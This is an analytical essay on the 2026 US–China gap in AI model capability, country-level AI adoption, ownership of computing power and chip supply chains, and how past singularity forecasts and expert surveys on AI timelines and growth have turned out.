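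The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference when it ran tests it had chosen in advance on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, by more than 30 points on a set of hacking challenges and on the two non-public tests, but by at most seven on the others. On one of the non-public tests, which has models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5.

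CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a rating of 800, on a scale that works like Elo points in chess. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, but the private tests described above also show a US lead.

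The lag is smaller for some newer models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open model matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, and that every frontier model in that time was American.

### Three per cent or 28 per cent

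Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Business Today (2026) quotes it as saying that they "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap shrank from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn.

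In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the leading American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28% lower.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When two models both get most questions right, their scores can't differ much. DeepSeek's model failed 18.9% of the test and Anthropic's 16.6%, so DeepSeek's failed about 14% more often. CAISI found in April that DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100% on one set of mathematics problems, but they were 34 points apart at rewriting programs. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was four points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in the summer, and harder tests introduced since then may account for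 part of the 18-point gap in November.

A percentage gap in scores therefore doesn't show how far apart two countries are. The lag in months is easier to interpret, and most careful estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months.

### A steady lag and a widening gap

Sandberg's question concerns the gap in what people can do, which can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. Before the first reasoning models came out in 2024, the frontier of Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a follower three months behind trailed by 1.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag amounts to 3.5 points.

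METR's time horizons, whose doubling time has fallen from seven months to about 3.6, show how large the effect can be. If a follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, the leader's horizon is longer by these factors:

| Follower's delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

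To keep the leader's advantage at a factor of two, the delay would have to fall from 7 months to 3.6. Epoch AI found no such fall, and its estimate of the overall lag rose slightly between its two studies. On this evidence, the frontier has recently advanced faster than its capabilities have spread. The delay is still measured in months, though, and the leader's relative advantage would stop growing if the frontier's pace levelled off.

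In computer security, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. On CAISI's test of how far models can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21, GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57. Open models were taking less time to reach the old frontier, but the new frontier was now much further ahead of it.

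Comparing published models also understates the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI points out that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place while only selected users could try it. If a company uses its best model internally for three months before release, a follower that looks four months behind is really seven months behind, unless the follower is holding something back as well. The delay matters most if companies use the unreleased models to do research, as Anthropic does.

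### Who uses it

Most people will benefit from AI by using it rather than building it. In its September Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) divided each country's share of the use of its model Claude by that country's share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means that use per working-age person equals the world average. Israel scored 7, Singapore about 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age Israeli therefore used Claude about 35 times as much as a working-age Nigerian.

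Across countries, 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude five times as much per person, so use would be less unequal than income. By contrast, use of the older technologies that Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied was far more unequal than income. But Claude is one product, and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China and some other countries. In its next report, in January 2026, Anthropic found that the differences between countries persisted, while use across American states was converging fast enough to even out within two to five years if the pace held.

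*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), a report by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, measures how many people use generative AI, not how much they use it. It estimates that 16.3% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Among people of working age, the share rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the "Global South". Microsoft described this as a widening divide because the difference grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. The ratio stayed at about 1.75, so the poorer countries kept pace in relative terms. Six months is too short to establish a trend in either measure.

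A country can lead in building AI without leading in using it. In Microsoft's figures, the United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64% of working-age people using AI, followed by Singapore with 61%. The United States, which had built every frontier model, ranked 24th with 28%.

Neither report measures how much people benefit from AI. In Microsoft's data, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who runs agents all day both count as users. The history of older technologies suggests that how intensively people use AI matters as well as how many have tried it. Part of the gain also goes to the model's owner, so a country can use a great deal of AI and still send much of the income from it abroad.

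### Who owns the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, as universities and government laboratories fell behind. The performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, so an owner who stops buying does not stay near the front for long. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters, and Chinese owners often keep theirs secret, so the national shares are rough.

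Computing power limits followers less than leaders, because followers can often reach an old frontier with far less of it than the leaders needed. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many to train GPT-5, which CAISI found equally capable. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training computation. Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but only very large errors would remove the pattern. Better algorithms explain some of the difference. Followers can also train on the answers of stronger models, which is called distillation, and learn from what others publish.

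Models also need less computing power over time to match older abilities. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. That lag is short compared with Comin and Hobijn's 45 years, but long in a field that doubles every few months.

The saving does not extend to advancing the frontier. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that China's abundant electricity, engineers and data will not close the gap, because China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory. Chinese researchers have less computing power for experiments, and their pay is roughly an eighth of what American laboratories offer. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Ahmed expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months as access to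 chips tightens and American companies crack down on distillation.

### A second Great Divergence

Historians call the gap that opened between the first industrial countries and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI could open another. It compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, presented figures on investment, model performance and adoption, and credited American policy with putting the country in a strong position. A government has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures on computing power and on who builds the best models support the claim of an American lead.

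The comparison with the nineteenth century is weaker on how the gap would open. Comin and Mestieri argue that incomes diverged then partly because machines took so long to reach other countries. In most of the world, anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model on the day it is released, and open models a few months behind it are free to download. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that use grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. OpenAI, which supplied the paper's data, reported that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

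This contrary reading has its own weakness, because growth is easier from a low base. Incomes can also diverge after a technology has arrived everywhere if some countries use it far more intensively, as happened in the twentieth century. With AI, that could happen if some countries have more data centres, more electricity and more firms able to reorganise their work. If AI mainly remains a service that people rent, the American lead looks more like that of a successful export industry than like Britain's in 1850. If machines start to replace workers on a large scale, who owns the machines and chips will matter much more, and the Council's comparison will be more apt.

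### How many countries a model needs

Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology by itself is between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. A small team can train a strong model. Qian estimates that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But such a team depends on chips that no country makes alone.

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) estimated in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* that the United States contributed 39% of the value in the world's chip supply chain, its partners in Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea a combined 53%, and China 6%. Many steps in the chain depend on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and those machines need German mirrors and lasers. Taiwan's TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips,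 while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory used with them.

Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, counted more than 50 points in the chain where a single region had over 65% of the world market. They estimated that making every region self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The study comes from a consultancy and the American chip industry's trade association, which had reason to emphasise the cost of breaking up trade. Even if their estimate is right, a few very rich countries could afford a trillion dollars over a decade, so self-sufficiency is possible for them.

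By these figures, the smallest self-sufficient group today is an alliance of rich countries with about a billion inhabitants, much nearer the upper end of Sandberg's range. China is the one country trying to build the whole chain itself, and despite its 1.4 billion people and large chip industry, it is still short of advanced chips and memory. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that isolated groups fall behind, and against the idea that one company could cut itself off and outgrow the world with present technology.

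The same dependence lets the countries that control the chokepoints slow others down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

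## How past forecasts turned out, and what experts now expect

Much of this dispute is about timing, and people have been guessing at dates since the 1960s. Several of those dates have now passed or are near.

| Year | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–65 | Good: explosive progress in science in 1978, and an ultraintelligent machine probably within the century | Wrong |
| 1993 | Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided, with four years left |
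| 1997 | Bostrom: superhuman AI by about 2033 | Undecided |
| 1998 | Yudkowsky: a target of 2005 | Missed |
| 1998 | Hanson: a faster growth mode by about 2048, doubling output every one month to four years | Undecided, no sign yet |
| 1998 | Sandberg: if chips stop shrinking on schedule around 2020, makers may turn to many processors in parallel | Right, and sooner than expected |
| 2008 | Hanson: copying the brain is the best chance of machine intelligence within a century | Wrong so far |

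The people in this debate have been worse at predicting how machine intelligence would come about than at predicting when it would arrive or what would follow.

### Dates

Yudkowsky's 2005 date for the singularity was a goal, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of reaching with a hundred million dollars a year. *The Plan to Singularity*, a proposal to start an AI industry with open-source software, set the target at 2010, "assuming we get started soon". His 1998 forecast was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030, so it could still come true. But the targets show how badly he underestimated the job, since the leading AI companies now spend far more than a hundred million dollars every year.

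Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that, barring a catastrophe, the singularity was still the most likely future and that he had not changed his dates for it. He defined it there as the creation of beings that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Today's AI systems don't meet that definition, as Epoch AI showed by testing them on its own work. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his forecast window.

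Vinge based his predicted dates on hardware, and he expected thinking machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Computers have since reached that level. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was probably enough to match what a brain does. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about that many, so by that estimate a training cluster of 100,000 of them has roughly 100,000 times the power of a brain. Computers passed the brain's estimated power years before AI could do most of what people can, so hardware alone was a poor guide to the date.

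Sceptics also made forecasts. In a 2004 talk, summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling said the singularity felt like a relic of the 1990s and had no business model. In an essay for Edge (2013), he wrote that "all the symptoms are absent" and that Google would never finance such a thing. He was right that nothing dramatic was about to happen in 2013, but Google bought DeepMind a year later, so he was wrong about whether anyone would pay for such work.

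Hanson's June 1998 forecast has the most time left. Even its slowest version, a doubling every four years, requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate.

### Routes

Hanson's forecast about copying the brain comes from his 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. He explained the scenario in a blog post that November, and *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* summarises the post as his account of the most likely takeoff.

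Hanson also bet money on it with Joshua Fox, at even odds. They will settle the bet when machines with at least human-level general intelligence control more computing power than biological people do, counting brains as computers. If most of that machine power then belongs to copies of brains, Fox pays Hanson what $3,000 invested in the American stock market on the day of the bet is then worth. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox the same amount. They agreed to judge borderline cases by whether the systems are closer to a copy of the cell connections in one person's brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

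By Carlsmith's estimate, the world's eight billion people have as much computing power as eight billion H100 chips. If AI systems ran on the equivalent of 30 million H100s, that number would have to double about eight times before the bet could be settled. Fox is well ahead in the bet, because today's most capable systems are neural networks trained with the kind of algorithms that AI journals publish.

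Hanson based his bet on the argument that a mind, like a language or a legal code, contains a huge amount of detail fitted to its surroundings, and that copying this detail takes much less work than inventing it again. Language models do copy a great deal of human detail, but from text that people wrote. Hanson was probably right that AI would have to inherit much of what people know, and wrong that it could do so only by scanning brains.

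Brain copying has also made progress. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a wiring map of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons to take up to 17 years, with manual checking alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Because of new microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI that traces neurons, the essay's author now thinks the map could take about five years and cost $100 million. The author expects an emulation of a human brain in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

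*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and expects it to approach $1 by 2030. Mapping all 86 billion neurons in the human brain for $100 billion would mean spending about $1.20 on each. The report says the main obstacle is a lack of good experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms.

Simulating a brain takes more than a complete map of it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists recording the brain's activity and modelling it digitally as separate requirements. The company Eon Systems says it has connected a simulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, and it plans to do the same for a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A newer fly map led to a wave of videos of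 virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how they worked, and in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) he writes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run all the way from sensation to movement.

Other participants also misjudged how AI would develop. Finney and colleagues record that in September 1998 Vinge thought the most likely scenario was a very abrupt takeoff from a large number of small devices spread through the world. AI has instead developed in a few enormous data centres. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write a small "seed" program that would then rewrite itself. Chislenko argued that if people could model an insect's mind and then got a million times more computing power, they would have only "a lot of very fast insects". That would be true if researchers had run the same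 program faster, but they used the extra power to train larger networks on more data, and those networks gained abilities that the small ones lacked.

### Consequences

Sandberg did best, although he meant his account of chips as a warning against extending curves, not as a prediction. He imagined that Moore's law would require components a few atoms across by about 2020, but that these might not be ready until 2030. The industry might then lose interest in faster hardware and write more efficient software, or it might link huge numbers of processors together. Single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, and engineers responded by putting many on each chip. AI chips now have thousands of small processing units, and AI companies have also improved their software.

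Most of the other claims about consequences concern the world after superintelligence, so nobody can score them yet.

### Vinge's signs

In his 1998 replies, Vinge made his forecast easier to test by listing three signs that the singularity was coming and others that it was not.

Vinge's most important forecast was a shift from engineered software to less predictable systems, more like living things. In 1998 he thought that in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe the strongest systems in animal terms. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field turned to systems that developers train. Vinge also expected people to accept unpredictable software where lives were at stake, as they had always accepted working animals. Driverless taxis that rely on trained networks now carry passengers. Conventional software has not disappeared, however,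 and AI systems write a great deal of it, which programmers test and review in the usual way.

Another sign was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between industries. The evidence for it is weak and mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Two months later, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American job market as a whole. Both studies are more than a year old and cover much weaker AI than today's. Labour's falling share of American output doesn't prove that jobs have been lost, because pay can lag behind output while employment holds up.

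Vinge also expected that the most effective research organisations would stop suffering from crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which implies that such workers are still hard to find. AI has begun to ease the shortage at a few companies, judging by METR's estimate that it has made Anthropic's research considerably faster, but these companies still compete for people.

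Vinge proposed a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Whether this is true depends on how improvement is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about twelvefold between March 2025 and November 2026. If the Counterpoint applied to METR's time horizon, each doubling of computing power would have added the same number of hours, and the horizon would have grown slowly and steadily. Instead, it grew from about one hour to 27 over that period. Scores on Epoch AI's own index, however, have risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year, as would be expected under the Counterpoint. Better training methods account for part of both gains, so neither measure isolates the effect of hardware.

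In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a scenario without a singularity, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Larger and larger software projects would fail so completely that their owners had to abandon them. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail before reaching any physical limit. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

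Complexity still causes expensive failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. But Vinge expected some disasters on either path. The current boom in computing investment is the opposite of his scenario, and a collapse in that investment would be the clearest reason to take the Counterpoint seriously again.

### How AI researchers' dates moved

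One person's forecast can be right by luck, so large surveys are better evidence of what experts know. Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without a major disruption. The results are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (352 respondents in 2016) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2,778 respondents in 2023). The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

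| Survey | Machines can do every task | Years away | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The researchers' forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one year. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers were probably reacting to a system that everybody could see.

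Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers' forecasts for these two events were 69 years apart, solely because the questions were worded differently. This is a good reason not to rely on any single forecast year from these surveys. How the forecasts changed between surveys is more informative, since researchers answered the same questions each time.

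The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach particular milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and it was doing so by 2023. They expected it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050, and it did so in 2025. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and no robot could by then. They were too pessimistic about language and mathematics and too optimistic about handling objects, so it would be wrong to shift all their forecasts by the same amount.

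The survey supported Vinge less on speed. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Most researchers therefore expected something closer to More's surge than to a change within weeks.

### Tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, compares forecasts by experts with those by superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts about AI and other dangers, explained them to one another and revised them.

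Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters expected AI to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in 2035, and gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025. Experts expected it in 2030 and gave an 8.6% chance for 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's review of the short-range questions, found that on the AI questions superforecasters had on average given about a 10% chance to the actual outcomes, and experts about 25%.

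Some participants in the singularity debate did better on the same event. In early 2022 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The result is some evidence that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster, but one result can't establish that. The experts in the tournament had given the gold medal almost four times the chance that the other group had, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now think it 79% likely that the experts had the better model of progress in mathematics.

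### The mathematics of 2026

Few people foresaw how quickly AI would go from contests to research. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to choose and prove theorems fit for top journals in about 2059. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the answer the field's most important result of the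 year so far. Computers have checked both proofs line by line.

These results do not fully meet the survey's condition, because people chose the problems and Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But the hardest part, finding the proof, happened more than thirty years earlier than the researchers forecast.

Even in late 2025 most experts expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute had set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of more than 300 specialists who regularly answer questions about AI. The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Neither the panel nor the researchers in the surveys were asked about VP ≠ VNP, so nobody can say how many would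 have missed it.

The mathematician Terence Tao came closer with a 2023 forecast that was bold at the time but now looks cautious. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, he expected that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research".

### Growth

Economists have changed their minds much less than AI researchers. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu calculated that AI would profitably take over or assist 4.6% of the work in the economy within ten years and cut the cost of that work by 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. The method is reasonable for a technology that only makes existing work cheaper, but the result depends on the inputs. If AI reached 20% of the work and halved its cost, the gain would be 10%. Acemoglu's inputs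 came from studies of much weaker systems than today's.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists and others to forecast the American economy. The median forecast was growth of about 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s.

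That is hard to reconcile with the growth models, in which machines able to do nearly all work speed up growth much more. Economists may be allowing for weak links, regulation and slow adoption, or they may not believe the scenario they were asked to imagine. At the other extreme, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. His company profits if people believe him, but he also knows more than most economists about what the unreleased models can do.

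People who follow AI closely disagree just as much about timing. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and a major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. The weakness in that inference is that a computer can check a proof, but nobody can check as easily whether a research direction is promising.

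Ege Erdil, who had argued in 2023 that AI could plausibly cause explosive growth, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the middle of his range for full automation of work at 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His date and Patel's differ by roughly a decade, but both expect machines to take over most work within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

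### What a good record is worth

If forecasters could predict AI a few years ahead, that would count only slightly against the unpredictability claim. Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that experts in Tetlock's earlier research became less accurate the further ahead they looked, approaching chance at about five years. Short-range forecasters mostly extend trends, and a trend continues only while its causes do. METR's time horizons have kept growing because people keep building larger data centres and improving training methods. Superintelligence would change who does that work and what they want from it, so the trend would give no information about what came next.

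In the 2022 tournament, participants who did better on the short-range questions did not hold noticeably different views about the danger from AI by 2100. If accuracy over three years told us much about who understood the long run, the most accurate participants should have agreed with one another more than the rest did. This is weak evidence, because few of the short-range questions concerned AI and nobody yet knows the right answer for 2100.

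Forecasters who tell a whole story face a further problem, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that such a story is sure to get many things wrong, but that he still finds it valuable. It therefore makes more sense to judge such a scenario claim by claim than as a single forecast.

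In his 2010 talk, Vinge asked whether people knew more than in 1993 about what the world would be like after the singularity. He answered no, because the most intelligent participants would be beyond us. He asked the same about the years leading up to it and answered "maybe 'yes'". Forecasters have since predicted those years poorly, mostly by underestimating progress. Their mistakes make Vinge's dates more plausible than they looked in 2013, but don't show that he was right about the world after the singularity.
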